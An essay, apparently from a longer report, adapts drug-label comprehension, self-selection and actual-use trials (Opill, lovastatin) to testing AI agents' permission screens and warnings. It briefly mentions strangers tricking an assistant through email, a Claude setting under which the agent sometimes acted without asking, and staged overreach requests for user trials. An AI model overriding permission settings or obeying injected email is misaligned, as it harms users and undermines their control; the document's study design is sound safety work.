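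Before testing whether people understand a permission screen, a developer should check that the screen is accurate. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes acted without asking, for example when it created an email draft. A person who took the setting to mean that Claude would always ask first would have given the correct answer in a comprehension study but been wrong about what Claude did. In Claude Cowork, which works on files on the user's computer, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to take back access to a folder during the session in which they had granted it. They did not test users' understanding, and the products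 may have changed since.

### What people understand of permission screens

The best-known test of permission screens was on Android phones, which in 2011 listed an app's permissions just before the user installed it. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered all three comprehension questions, eight (2.6%) got all of them right. On average, respondents answered 21% of the questions correctly.

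An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong ones. Under a looser measure, 53% of answers included at least one correct option, which is still far below 90%. People who said they had checked permissions before their last download did only a little better than the rest, averaging 30% against 19%.

Many of the mistakes resemble those in the Opill study, in that people relied on a broad phrase and overlooked a specific one. Android put the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly said that it let an app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. The researchers also made a mistake, writing the camera question in the belief that the permission gave no access to stored photos and later discovering that every app could already view and edit them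 without any permission.

Asking people how well they understand an agent is a poor substitute for testing them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 73% said they fully understood what their agents did. Yet almost half of the 18 practitioners they interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups may have differed, or a long conversation may expose gaps that a tick-box does not.

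Other studies are too small to settle the matter. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a new design for permission requests with 16 participants. *PrivWeb* (2025) tested a privacy tool for agents that browse the web with 14 participants, 11 of whom had a university degree. Even if all 14 had answered a comprehension question correctly, the 95% confidence interval would have extended down to 77%. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had only 9 to 13 people in each group it compared, but it suggests where misunderstandings begin. Users worked out what an agent could do mainly by watching what happened, because the product gave them few clear cues. Some described only the first step of a job, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

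Developers can't treat a click on "agree" as evidence that users understood the warnings. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) quizzed people on a privacy policy. When they were free to accept the policy whatever their score, 96.9% of those who passed and 97.3% of those who failed accepted it.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is also not enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 participants, people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that was inclined to agree with them. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference to how they saw it. More explicit banners about its flattery made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. People could therefore understand a warning and still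 not act on it.

No published study appears to have tested an agent's warnings the way companies test a drug label, with targets set in advance, scenario questions and enough weaker readers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes the usability of agent permissions as an open problem. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the chatbot experiment had more than five times as many participants as the Opill study.

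### Three warnings a developer could test

The warnings below are for an imaginary assistant with access to email and a payment card. They cover things that software can't reliably work out. If a developer can block a dangerous action, doing so is safer than warning people about it.

| Warning | Scenario question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not connect a work email account unless your employer has said yes.** The assistant can read every message in it. | Dana is a school nurse. She wants the assistant to sort her school email. She has not asked the school. Is it okay or not okay for her to connect it? Why? | Not okay, because the school has not agreed. |
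| **Strangers can trick the assistant by email.** If it asks to pay a bill you don't know, find out who sent the bill before you say yes. | Sam asks the assistant to pay his bills. It asks him to approve $240 for a company he has never heard of. What should Sam do? | Find out where the bill came from before approving it. |
| **Closing the app does not stop a job.** Press Stop. Then check what the assistant has already done, because Stop does not undo it. | Lee asks the assistant to sell his bike online. An hour later he changes his mind and closes the app. What, if anything, does he still need to do? | Press Stop, and check for an advert or messages that have already gone out. |

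Dana's question tests whether people understand an outright ban. Some will probably say that she can go ahead if she tells the assistant to skip the pupils' health notes. They would be treating "do not" as "be careful", much as Opill's participants treated "do not use" as "ask a doctor". If this answer were common, the developer would need to rewrite the warning.

Lee's question has two parts, and the developer should score them separately. Opill's missed-tablet results suggest that more people will remember to press Stop than to look for the advert. Interviewers should not offer "check with the company" as a possible answer to Sam's question, because it sounds sensible and people who had missed the point of the warning might choose it for that reason.

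## Testing whether the right people choose to use the product

A woman who has had breast cancer may understand that women with that history should not take a certain pill, and still decide that it is fine for her. Label comprehension studies cannot detect this mistake because their questions are about imaginary people, such as Dana, the school nurse. In a self-selection study, researchers ask participants about themselves. For an agent, they would ask a real school nurse whether it is okay to connect her own work email.

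### How the study works

The method comes from the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013). Participants read the package, and an interviewer asks, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then a neutral follow-up, such as "Why do you say that?" Interviewers should not ask participants what they would do before starting the drug, because that question implies that participants should do something first.

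The interviewer takes a medical history only after the participant has decided whether to use the product, because an earlier question about diabetes would send a diabetic participant straight to the diabetes warning. The history shows whether the decision was right. Some studies also need a blood test or a physical examination, since people can be wrong about their own health.

Some decisions that look wrong should count as right. The FDA gives the example of a 54-year-old who says it is okay to take a drug labelled for people aged 55 and over. When asked why, the participant says they know the age limit and will turn 55 within a month. The FDA calls this a mitigating factor. A company has to define its mitigating factors before it enrols anyone, and give the agency enough detail to check each case.

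The FDA does not accept willingness to buy as a substitute for the self-selection question. People may decide not to buy a drug because it costs too much, or may buy it for someone else at home. Companies may ask about buying only after the self-selection questions.

As in comprehension studies, the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach a target set in advance. The target is typically 90% when the study recruits people who should not use the drug, and 85% when it recruits the general public.

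### Three scores from the same answers

Researchers sort participants into four groups by whether the drug suits them and whether they said it did. The numbers below are the FDA's for Opill and come from the first stage of ACCESS, the trial in which people later took the pill at home. Between 2019 and 2021, 1,772 people read the label and decided whether the pill was okay for them.

| | Right to use it | Wrong to use it |
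|---|---|---|
| **Selects it** | A: 1,483 (correct) | B: 67 (incorrect) |
| **Declines it** | C: 197 (incorrect) | D: 25 (correct) |

The 2013 guidance describes three ways to calculate a success rate from such a table. The last column below shows the rate each would have given if all 1,772 people had ignored the label and said yes.

| Measure | Formula | Opill | 95% interval | If everyone had said yes |
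|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who selected it, how many were right to? | A/(A+B) | 95.7% | 94.5–96.6% | 94.8% |
| Of everybody, how many decided correctly? | (A+D)/(A+B+C+D) | 85.1% | 83.4–86.7% | 94.8% |
| Of those who should not use it, how many declined? | D/(B+D) | 27.2% | 18.4–37.4% | 0% |

Only 92 of the 1,772 people should have declined, so their decisions hardly affect the 95.7% or the 85.1%. If everyone had ignored the label and selected the pill, the overall score would have been higher, because the 197 suitable people who declined would have chosen correctly. Only the 27.2%, the rate of correct deselection, shows whether the label did the doctor's job of screening out people at risk, and the FDA treats it as the critical measure. The problem also shows in the selection rates, which were 88% for suitable people and 73% for unsuitable people.

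The deselection rate can also mislead on its own. A label that scared off every reader would have a deselection rate of 100%. In ACCESS, 12% of the people who could have used Opill turned it down, and some of them may have gone without a reliable contraceptive as a result. A developer should publish all four numbers in the table so readers can calculate any rate they need.

### How 85% became 27%

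Opill's maker, HRA Pharma, reported a deselection rate of 85% from the same trial. That was already a failure against a 90% target, since the lower end of the interval was 75%. The FDA's reviewers then recounted in two steps:

| Count | People who should decline | People who did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 78 | 66 | 85% |
| After the FDA disregarded decisions about buying | 78 | 40 | 51% |
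| After the FDA reviewed 45 medical histories by hand | 92 | 25 | 27% |

Most of the first drop comes from 367 people who said the pill was okay for them to use, but did not want to buy it when interviewers then offered it at $10 a month. The company counted them as declining. The FDA moved 354 of them into the group that had selected the pill and kept the other 13 for individual review.

The case of one woman with unexplained bleeding between periods shows why the FDA objected. She said the pill was okay for her because none of the "do not use" warnings applied, and then turned it down because she was happy with her current birth control. The company counted this as a correct refusal. But she had not refused because of the label's warnings, so they would not stop her from buying the pill a year later if she wanted to change pills.

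The individual review covered people with a history of cancer, liver disease or unexplained bleeding. Reviewers reclassified 16 people from declining to selecting, and 14 from suitable to unsuitable. Some of the disagreements were about whether participants had recognised their own condition. One woman had never asked a doctor about her spotting "because it's normal to me". The company eventually classed her use as acceptable, but the FDA did not.

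The FDA's figure probably counts slightly too many people as failures. For unexplained bleeding, the label said to ask a doctor first, but participants couldn't leave, ask a doctor and come back. Of the 25 people with such bleeding, 17 counted as failures, and some of them might have asked before taking a tablet. On the other hand, interviewers had told participants to consider both the label and their own health history, which is more of a reminder than a shopper gets.

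Sober, Bradford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter … oral contraceptive*, give a third count of the same trial. They find 102 unsuitable people, of whom 66 (65%) declined the product. They also conclude that the label lets 98% of potential users choose appropriately. That figure matches the share of all 1,772 participants who remain after excluding the 36 unsuitable people who chose the product. If everyone had ignored the label and chosen the product, the same calculation would have given 94%.

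Their better argument is that a low deselection rate matters less if most of the people who wrongly choose the pill come to no harm. They judge that the contraceptive's benefit outweighed a theoretical risk for two-thirds of the people who chose wrongly, and that only one had a history of breast cancer. But the FDA counted two women with breast cancer who thought the pill was okay for them, one of whom tried to buy it. The label in this trial told anyone who had ever had any cancer not to use the pill, and 11 people with cancer selected it anyway.

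### Why the breast cancer study scored higher

A general trial will never include many breast cancer survivors, so the FDA asked the company for a separate study of them. Researchers recruited 206 women aged 31 to 50 with a history of the disease. By the FDA's count, 195 of them, or 95% (confidence interval 91% to 97%), said the pill was not okay for them, which met the 90% target.

The company's own figure was 97%. It had treated one woman as suitable because a doctor had told her she could take hormonal birth control. The FDA rejected this mitigating factor, arguing that someone with her history should be under a doctor's care, not deciding alone in a shop. The FDA also counted four women as having chosen the pill even though they said they would ask a doctor, because the label said "do not use". Six women had said the pill was okay for them. One of them had misread the warning as a recommendation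 and thought the pill was "for people who ever had breast cancer".

Several things could explain the gap between 95% and 27%. Someone who has had breast cancer knows it, whereas people with irregular bleeding may think it is normal. After ACCESS, the company had also changed the label's ban to name breast cancer instead of covering every cancer. A screening question about breast cancer may also have made the women think of it before they read the label.

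The participants were also unusually good readers. Only 5% had limited literacy, compared with 13% in ACCESS, and more than three-quarters had a college degree. They were interviewed without being offered the pill, so they gave up nothing by saying no to it. In ACCESS, people who wanted a contraceptive could leave with one.

The pass was also narrow. When the FDA left out 12 women who could not bear children and counted four who had declined for the wrong reason as errors, the rate fell to 92% and the lower end of the interval to 88%. ACCESS had too few breast cancer survivors to support precise conclusions about them. A better test would combine the two designs by recruiting people who should decline and offering them the real product.

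### A cholesterol pill that attracted the wrong buyers

In 2007 Merck tried for the third time to sell lovastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol, without a prescription. The intended buyers were people at moderate risk of a first heart attack. Men had to be at least 45 and women at least 55. All of them needed an LDL ("bad") cholesterol level between 130 and 170 and one more risk factor for heart disease.

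Merck's SELECT study tested the label on almost 1,500 potential customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA advisers nix OTC bid* (2007). Participants examined the box in a mock shop, where a pharmacist was available to answer questions. Some saw a label based on LDL cholesterol and others saw one based on total cholesterol. MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that, of the 662 people who saw the LDL label, 34 correctly said the drug was right for them and 439 correctly said it was not, so 71.5% decided correctly. Drug Store News' *FDA panel votes to keep Mevacor statin prescription-only* (2007) adds that 16% of those who chose the drug were right, compared with 98% of those who declined it.

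Together, these figures imply that about 180 people wrongly selected lovastatin and about 9 wrongly declined it. That makes a rough comparison with Opill possible:

| | Opill | Lovastatin (LDL label) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who were right to use the drug | 95% | about 6.5% |
| Of those who selected it, how many were right to? | 95.7% | 16% |
| Of everybody, how many decided correctly? | 85.1% | 71.5% |
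| Of those who should not use it, how many declined? | 27.2% | about 71% |

The lovastatin label turned away a much larger share of unsuitable people than Opill's did. Yet five out of six people who chose lovastatin were wrong to, because so few participants qualified. A company could raise the share of correct choices among people who choose its drug by recruiting more suitable participants, without changing the label. The comparison between the two drugs has limits, because some people who failed lovastatin's criteria merely had too little to gain from it, while most of Opill's exclusions concerned medical risks.

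Most of the mistakes involved the cholesterol rule. *Can Consumers Self-Select for Appropriate Use of an Over-the-Counter Statin?* (Brass, Vassil and colleagues, 2008) checked each criterion separately among people who selected the drug. With the LDL label, 82% met the age rule and 82% met the risk-factor rule, but only 36% met the cholesterol rule. With the total-cholesterol label, 50% met the cholesterol rule. FDA reviewers found that many participants understood what the drug was for and who should avoid it. But *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (FDAnews, 2007) reports that they thought no label design could easily teach people to decide whether to use the drug from cholesterol numbers and risk factors.

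Some of the people who chose wrongly were too healthy for the drug and others were too ill. Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, given for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the switch, drew on an FDA medical officer's analysis. Of the people who decided to buy lovastatin, 75% were unsuitable. More than a fifth of the buyers had such a low risk of heart disease that no evidence showed the drug would help them. About 30% of participants with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke also wanted to buy it, although they needed a doctor's care. These figures describe buying, so they should not be mixed with the self-selection rates in the table.

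People already taking a cholesterol drug were a particular worry. Over 30% of these participants thought the nonprescription statin was also right for them, Drug Store News reported. Of those, 55% would have replaced their current drug with it, often to save money, and 28% would have taken both. For most, switching would have meant taking a weaker statin, and taking both drugs could increase the risk of muscle damage.

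The two sides could describe the same mistakes differently. Brass and colleagues report that almost 90% of women under 55 correctly said lovastatin was not for them, and that women under 55 made up only 9% of everyone who selected it. Wolfe points out that 29% of the women who selected it were under 55, which matters because lovastatin can harm a fetus. All three figures can be true because each is a percentage of a different group.

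Brass and colleagues concluded that consumers could decide appropriately whether to use the drug, but William Shrank of Harvard Medical School, an FDA adviser, concluded that "patients couldn't figure out whether the drug was for them". Another adviser, Thomas Pickering of Columbia University, accepted the risk of wrong choices because statins are very safe and many people who need one go without. His argument is reasonable for a healthy buyer who takes an unnecessary tablet, but less convincing for a heart patient who gives up a stronger drug to save money.

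### Who should not connect an agent?

Researchers could fill in these tables because each drug had a stated use. In ACCESS, the FDA's reviewers noticed 50 people who wanted Opill for something other than preventing pregnancy, such as regulating their periods, and more than half of them were adolescents. An agent that can sell a car and send a birthday greeting has no single use to compare people's intentions with. For most adults, the question "Is it okay for you to use this assistant?" has no right answer because it depends on the task. For example, a nurse can safely let the agent order her groceries but should not give it access to the hospital's email.

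A developer can more easily say who should not grant a particular permission than who should not use the product at all. Telling nurses not to use the assistant would keep them from using it for grocery shopping with no gain in safety, though the rule would be simpler to explain. A few exclusions, such as one based on age, make sense for the whole product.

A usable criterion has to describe a serious harm and depend on something users know about themselves or can easily find out. Researchers must also be able to check it, or they will not know whether a participant belongs in group B or group D. Here are five candidates for a consumer agent:

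| Do not grant this permission if... | Permission | Reason | Could software check instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are under 18 | Any | A child is less likely to recognise a scam or a bad deal, and a parent may have to pay for it | Partly, with an age check |
| you have no backup of these files | Changing or deleting files | A mistaken deletion would be permanent | Often, and the agent could make its own backup |
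| the account holds other people's confidential information, and whoever is responsible for it has not agreed | Reading email or documents | Patients, pupils or clients would suffer from a leak, and the user cannot accept that risk for them | Poorly, because a personal account may also hold such information |
| you have no way to reverse a payment | Paying | The user would bear the whole cost of an error or a fraud | Usually, from the payment method |
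| you cannot read the language it will write in | Sending messages | The user could not tell what they were approving | Partly, by asking which languages the user reads |

Software can at least partly check four of these criteria. The criterion about confidential information most needs a self-selection study, because the agent would have to read the account to find out whether it contains any.

Lovastatin shows the risk of asking people to apply several criteria at once. If users applied each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, only 77% would get all five right. A drug's box has to list every criterion together, but an agent can ask about backups when it first needs to delete a file, and about payments when it first needs to pay.

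An agent's user may also become unsuitable later. A drug buyer sees the label again on each new box, but someone who connects an email account to an agent in March and starts work at a school in September may never be asked again whether the agent is suitable for them. The developer could repeat the question every few months, or when the agent detects a new kind of account.

Criteria based on permissions still do not cover the dangers of particular tasks. A person with an ordinary email account might ask the agent to answer a landlord's eviction letter, a task nobody could have listed when the person connected the account. Researchers could study these decisions by asking participants to list the jobs they need to do that week and say which they would hand over to the agent. Independent experts would then judge each choice. But the experts might disagree on a job like the eviction letter,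 and then the researchers could not score the answer. A developer can therefore define unsuitable users for a limited set of permissions, but cannot list them all for a general-purpose agent.

### Running the study on an agent

A study of the confidentiality criterion could combine the strengths of Opill's two studies:

1. Recruit people whose email accounts hold confidential information, such as teachers, nurses and legal assistants, without telling them why they were chosen.
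2. Show them the real permission screen on their own phone.
3. Ask, "Is it okay for you to connect this account?" and then, "Why do you say that?"
4. Let them press "Connect", with the test version set to stop before it reads any messages. ACCESS did something similar when it let people try to buy Opill and then turned away those with a history of cancer.
5. Only then ask about their job, what the account contains and whether their employer has agreed.

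The study should let participants who want to ask their employer stop and return a few days later, which ACCESS did not allow. The developer also needs to decide which mitigating factors it will accept before the study starts. For example, a teacher whose school has approved the assistant in writing is a suitable user, even if she forgets to mention this at first. A teacher who promises to tell the assistant to ignore pupils' medical notes is still unsuitable, because the assistant would have permission to read them.

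Sign-ups, like purchases, cannot replace asking people whether the product is okay for them, because people may decline it for reasons unrelated to risk. A nurse who avoids the assistant because she dislikes its maker has not recognised a risk to her patients. Surveys of which tasks people would delegate have a similar weakness unless the researchers also establish whether each person should delegate them. Hundreds of people in ACCESS thought Opill was okay for them but did not buy it. If an agent were free, fewer people would probably drop out at that step, so more of those who wrongly thought it was okay for them would go on to use it.

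The number of participants depends on four things: the target, the rate the developer expects, the confidence level and the power. Power is the chance that the study will pass if the expected rate is correct, and the FDA recommends at least 80%. Suppose that the target is 90% and the developer expects 95% of unsuitable people to decline. A standard approximation gives:

n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)]² ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 238

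The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 95% interval and the 0.84 to 80% power. The study needs about 240 people who should decline, and it passes if no more than 14 of them say yes. With the exact interval that the Opill studies used, the chance of passing is slightly below 80%, so a cautious developer would recruit a few more people.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the expected rate. If only 92% of unsuitable people would decline, the same formula gives almost 1,700 participants, because the study has to distinguish 92% from 90%. The FDA advises basing the expected rate on a pilot study or on similar products. A developer that guessed 95% without a pilot might spend its whole budget on a study that was likely to fail.

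All 240 participants have to be people who should decide against using the agent. ACCESS enrolled 1,772 people, but only 92 of them should have decided against using the product, and 89 of those 92 would have had to do so to meet a 90% target. If unsuitable users were equally rare among an agent's customers, a developer would have to enrol about 4,600 members of the public to find 240. Recruiting unsuitable users directly is much cheaper, but a developer with a separate target for each of the five criteria would need about 1,200 of them, or fewer if some met more than one criterion. About 80 in each group of 240 should have limited literacy, to match the share the FDA asks for. The study also needs people who could safely connect their accounts, because otherwise a screen that deterred everyone would pass.

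## Testing what people do when they use it unsupervised

Comprehension and self-selection studies end before people start using the product at home. Actual-use trials cover the weeks or months that follow, when people can make mistakes even if they were right to choose the product. For example, a nurse may rightly decide that an assistant is safe for her personal email, then three weeks later approve a payment without reading the request.

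### How an actual-use trial works

The FDA may want such a trial when the main risks come after the purchase, such as people skipping doses, taking too many, or continuing to take the drug when they should stop and see a doctor. The trial measures whether people follow the directions, stop when they should, and seek help when they need it. It also records their side effects. It usually has no comparison group.

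Brass's *Using clinical research to inform regulatory decisions for OTC drugs* describes the main steps. Researchers advertise the product much as a company would, and people who respond visit a mock pharmacy. They look at the package, decide whether the drug suits them, and buy it if they want it. They can return to buy more, and the researchers try not to prompt them.

Many people drop out between screening and follow-up. In a trial of the weight-loss drug orlistat, researchers screened 703 people. Of the 681 who were eligible, 543 thought the drug was appropriate for them, 339 wanted to buy it, 262 did, and 237 used it and supplied follow-up data. More than 95% of users took it with meals, as they should, and fewer than 3% exceeded the maximum dose. But fewer than half took a multivitamin as directed, which a single score for "correct use" would have hidden.

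These trials can only approximate ordinary use. Participants sign consent forms, fill in diaries and answer calls from nurses, all of which may remind them of things a real buyer would forget. Brass also points out that the trials leave out advertising, peer pressure and rumours about a drug's effects.

### Opill at home

The second phase of ACCESS, the Opill trial, shows how closely a trial can imitate a real sale. According to HRA Pharma's *Opill (Norgestrel 0.075 mg Tablets) for Rx-to-OTC Switch* (2023), the company mailed about 1.6 million advertisements and ran online ads that drew over 98 million views. The trial had 36 sites: 25 pharmacies, 10 clinics and one site that enrolled adolescents remotely during the pandemic. Pharmacy customers paid with their own money and saw the consent form only after deciding whether to buy, so that it would not influence their decision. The form did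 not mention that the company would later refund the cost of the pills.

In the 24-week trial, 955 people obtained the pill, 883 recorded using it, and 53% of users completed the trial. Users recorded each day's tablets in an electronic diary, and nurses phoned them up to seven times.

By the company's count, users took a pill on 93% of the days they reported on, and took 96% of doses at about the right time. Laurora, Henrie and colleagues also report in *Evaluation of adherence to a daily progestin-only pill* that 85% of participants took the pill on at least 85% of days, and conclude that consumers were "highly adherent".

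That last measure missed its target of 85%, because the lower end of its confidence interval was 82%. The FDA considers it the most meaningful of the three. A score of 93% of days could mean that everyone missed one tablet every two weeks, or that most people missed none and a few missed dozens.

### More tablets than the trial had supplied

FDA reviewers then compared the diaries with the supply records and found that 261 of the 883 users (30%) had reported taking more tablets than they had received. These users reported 27,381 doses, and HRA Pharma calculated that 11,509 of those doses (42%) exceeded the supply.

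The comparison catches only extreme cases. It would miss a woman who bought 84 tablets, took 50 and reported taking 80. HBW Insight's *Cloud Over FDA Advisory Panel Meeting From ‘Over-Reporting’ In Birth Control OTC* quotes Teresa Michel, who directed the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, as saying "you really have to wonder about what happened with the other two-thirds". *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), in which the office's deputy director explained the FDA's decision, supports her doubt by noting that 39% of the remaining users had reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day.

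The FDA recalculated the results in two ways, first leaving out the 261 users and then counting all their use as incorrect:

| Measure | Target for lower end of interval | Company's result | Without the 261 | Counting the 261 as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which users took a tablet | 85% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Users who took it on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Doses taken at about the same time each day | 80% | 96% | 95% | 64% |

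Leaving out the 261 assumes everyone else kept an accurate diary. Counting them as incorrect users assumes they never took a tablet properly, which is surely too harsh. But even the resulting 62% may not be the lowest plausible figure for daily use, because it still relies on the other 622 diaries. The trial could not show whether most people would take the pill every day.

The diary's design probably contributed. Users could fill in a day's entry up to ten days late, and the software made them start at the earliest blank day and work forward. If they reported taking a tablet, it asked whether they had taken another, up to four times. They could also keep making entries after they had run out of pills. The company paid them for each entry, plus a monthly bonus for a complete diary. They earned the same whether or not they had taken the pill, but they could keep earning by reporting doses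 without buying more packs.

The company suspected that this incentive explained the largest excesses, but the FDA considered that speculative. People who over-reported were indeed more likely than the rest to have household incomes below $25,000 (39% against 29%). They were also more likely to have limited literacy (20% against 11%), so some may have misunderstood the diary or the directions for the pill. The company interviewed 76 of the 261 people who over-reported, one to three years after they had enrolled, and almost half said they had reported the extra doses by accident. The FDA gave these interviews little weight because memories fade and the interviewers had not used standard questions.

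Arthur Stone, a psychologist who advised the company, argued that self-report is the usual way to measure whether people take their medicine, and that electronic diaries are more accurate than paper ones. In HBW Insight's *First OTC Oral Contraceptive Has Advisory Panel's Unanimous Support Despite FDA's Data Concerns*, he adds that people also over-reported in a trial of Oxytrol, a bladder drug. He says researchers rarely see over-reporting because few trials let people keep making entries after their pills run out. This is a better defence of the company's conduct than of its results. If people over-report whenever researchers can detect it, then trials that had no way to detect it also deserve less trust.

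The company also reanalysed the data without each user's entries after the earliest date on which they could have run out of pills or stopped taking them. This removed 17,518 days and gave similar results, but the remaining entries came from the same diaries.

The FDA approved Opill anyway. Murry relied partly on the pregnancy rate in the trial, estimated at about 4.4 per 100 women a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8), compared with 14 to 28 for existing nonprescription methods such as condoms and spermicides. More than a third of participants had been using no contraception when they joined, so even imperfect use would probably prevent many pregnancies. The outside advisers had also voted unanimously in favour. But Murry wrote that, before starting the main trial, the FDA would expect future sponsors to run preliminary studies showing that people fill in the diary correctly.

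Before ACCESS, the company ran a similar trial called OPTION. It planned OPTION to last 16 weeks but stopped it about three months after the first visit because the electronic diary system had failed. According to the FDA, staff couldn't find some participants' records, and some staff could see participants' personal details. The company analysed none of the planned results from the 109 people who had recorded using the pill. It chose a new data-management supplier for ACCESS, but this did nothing to make people's entries accurate.

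### Do people seek help when they should?

Users of Opill were supposed to talk to a doctor if they had unusually heavy periods or bled for more than eight days. HRA Pharma could assess 45 people with such bleeding and judged that 32 of them (71%) had acted correctly. Sixteen of the 32 had stopped taking the pill, and nine had spoken to a health professional about the bleeding. The other seven had spoken to a health professional about something else, and two of them had done so before the bleeding started.

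Only nine of the 45 (20%) are known to have followed the instruction as written, although 93.5% of people in the comprehension study understood it. Some who sought no advice blamed the pill for their symptoms, and others were not worried. The two studies involved different people, and stopping the pill was a reasonable response, but the gap still supports the FDA's caution about predicting behaviour from comprehension.

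Emergencies were so rare that the trial of 883 people provided almost no evidence about what users would do in one. Only nine users reported sudden or severe abdominal pain, a possible sign of a pregnancy outside the womb, and three of them spoke to a professional about it. None had such a pregnancy.

### The lovastatin trial and the doctors in the background

Merck ran an actual-use trial called CUSTOM to support its second attempt to sell lovastatin without a prescription. *A Consumer Use Study of Over-the-Counter Lovastatin (CUSTOM)* (Melin, Struble and colleagues, 2004) describes the 26-week trial, which took place in imitation shops. Of the 3,316 people who considered the drug, 1,061 took at least one tablet. The paper reports that 84% made an appropriate initial decision and that 23 users (2%) did something that might have put their safety at risk.

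The 84% includes the 2,255 people who never took a tablet. Among those who did, only 10% met the label's criteria, according to Fox News' *FDA Panel Debates OTC Cholesterol Drug Safety*. Merck put the figure at 55% by also counting people who didn't meet the criteria but said they had talked to their doctor first. The Tan Sheet's *Mevacor OTC Actual-Use Study Data May Answer Future NDAC Questions* reports that nearly half of the high-risk patients who took the drug did so only after a doctor had approved.

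The FDA's advisers voted 20–3 against switching lovastatin to over-the-counter sale. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports that most of them did not expect people buying the drug off the shelf to consult doctors as often as the trial participants did. If they were right, the trial had partly measured doctors' judgment. Merck's side had a fair answer, since real buyers can also ask their doctors. Brass (2004), in *Consumer behavior in the setting of over-the-counter statin availability*, adds that people who needed stronger treatment seldom used the drug. But the trial could not show how many participants would have asked a doctor outside a study.

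CUSTOM also tested a stopping rule. According to Pink Sheet's *OTC Mevacor Label Illustrates New Approach Toward Approval* (2004), users were supposed to have a cholesterol test after six weeks, and to stop and see a doctor if their LDL was above 129. Only 63% had a follow-up test, so more than a third of users lacked the result they needed to decide whether to stop.

One adviser, Michael McClung, doubted that the approach was better than relying on physicians. A trial without a comparison group cannot show whether it was. The panel's chair, Alastair Wood, voted in favour because most people at risk were getting no treatment.

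### A trial for an agent

A developer could run an actual-use trial of the everyday assistant, with its access to email, a calendar and a payment card. The developer would advertise the assistant as planned for launch, and people would sign up on the real screens at the real price. They would see the consent form after deciding to use the assistant but before it opened any of their accounts. To learn whether people do better with the assistant than without it, the developer could make a randomly chosen group wait for access until the trial ended, then compare how the two groups' errands went.

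The trial should last at least eight weeks. People may read every approval request in the first few days, then stop once most have proved harmless. A short test would miss this change. The developer should keep the agent's version fixed during the trial or record each update so that researchers can separate the results by version.

Participants could use their own accounts or faithful copies. They have real reasons to care what the agent does in their own accounts, but its mistakes there have real consequences. In a copy, emails reach no one and the money is pretend, so people may approve things they would otherwise refuse. It makes sense to start with copies, fix the worst problems, and then move to real accounts with a low spending cap. If the cap makes the trial safe, the released product should have the same cap, because the trial won't have tested the agent without it.

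The agent's software can log every request, approval, refusal and reversal, so nobody has to remember what they did. Logs can also fail, so the FDA's new expectation for diaries makes sense for them too. In a pilot, staff could carry out a hundred known actions and check that the log contains all of them. They should also check who can open the records, given what happened in OPTION.

Serious overreach by agents may be as rare as abdominal pain was in ACCESS, so researchers would have to stage it. For example, when a participant asks for a train ticket, the agent could ask permission to buy it and then ask to email the itinerary to everyone in the participant's address book. The trial software would block the email whether or not the participant approved it. Researchers might stage six such requests over eight weeks, because more would make people unusually suspicious. Errors that agents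 have made in supervised company use would be good models for these requests, since invented errors may be too obvious.

Researchers would need several measures:

| Measure | What counts as success | Problem in the drug trials that it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked overreach | The user refuses a staged request, or cancels it before it would take effect | Too few real emergencies to study |
| Approved good requests | The user accepts a necessary step that looks similar to a staged one | A person who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score |
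| Completed tasks | The agent finishes the job and the user keeps the result | No comparison with people managing without the product |
| Recovery from errors | The user finds a staged mistake, such as a wrong date, and corrects it within two days | Reliance on people's memory of what they did |
| Seeking help | The user contacts support or another suitable person about the problem, after it arises | Credit for talking to a doctor about something else |
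| Adverse events | None, since researchers count every real loss, including losses to other people | Harm to people outside the trial goes unrecorded |

Recovery should be measured separately because catching a mistake late can still prevent the harm. Similarly, ACCESS counted people who missed a tablet but then used a condom as following the directions. Counted this way, Laurora and colleagues report, participants followed the directions for 97% of doses, though this figure also comes from the diaries.

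As in ACCESS, the developer should score people as well as events. If every user had a 90% chance of blocking each of six staged requests, independently of what they did with the other five, 53% of users would block all six and 89% would block at least five. But some users will probably block every staged request while others approve everything, and an average over all requests would hide the second group.

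Suppose the developer wants 85% of users to block at least five of the six, and expects 90% to do so. The formula used for self-selection studies then gives a sample of about 360 users. If only 53% finished, as in ACCESS, the developer would need to start with almost 700. It should also report what the dropouts did before they left, since people who had trouble with the agent may be more likely to quit.

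### Protecting participants and the people who write to them

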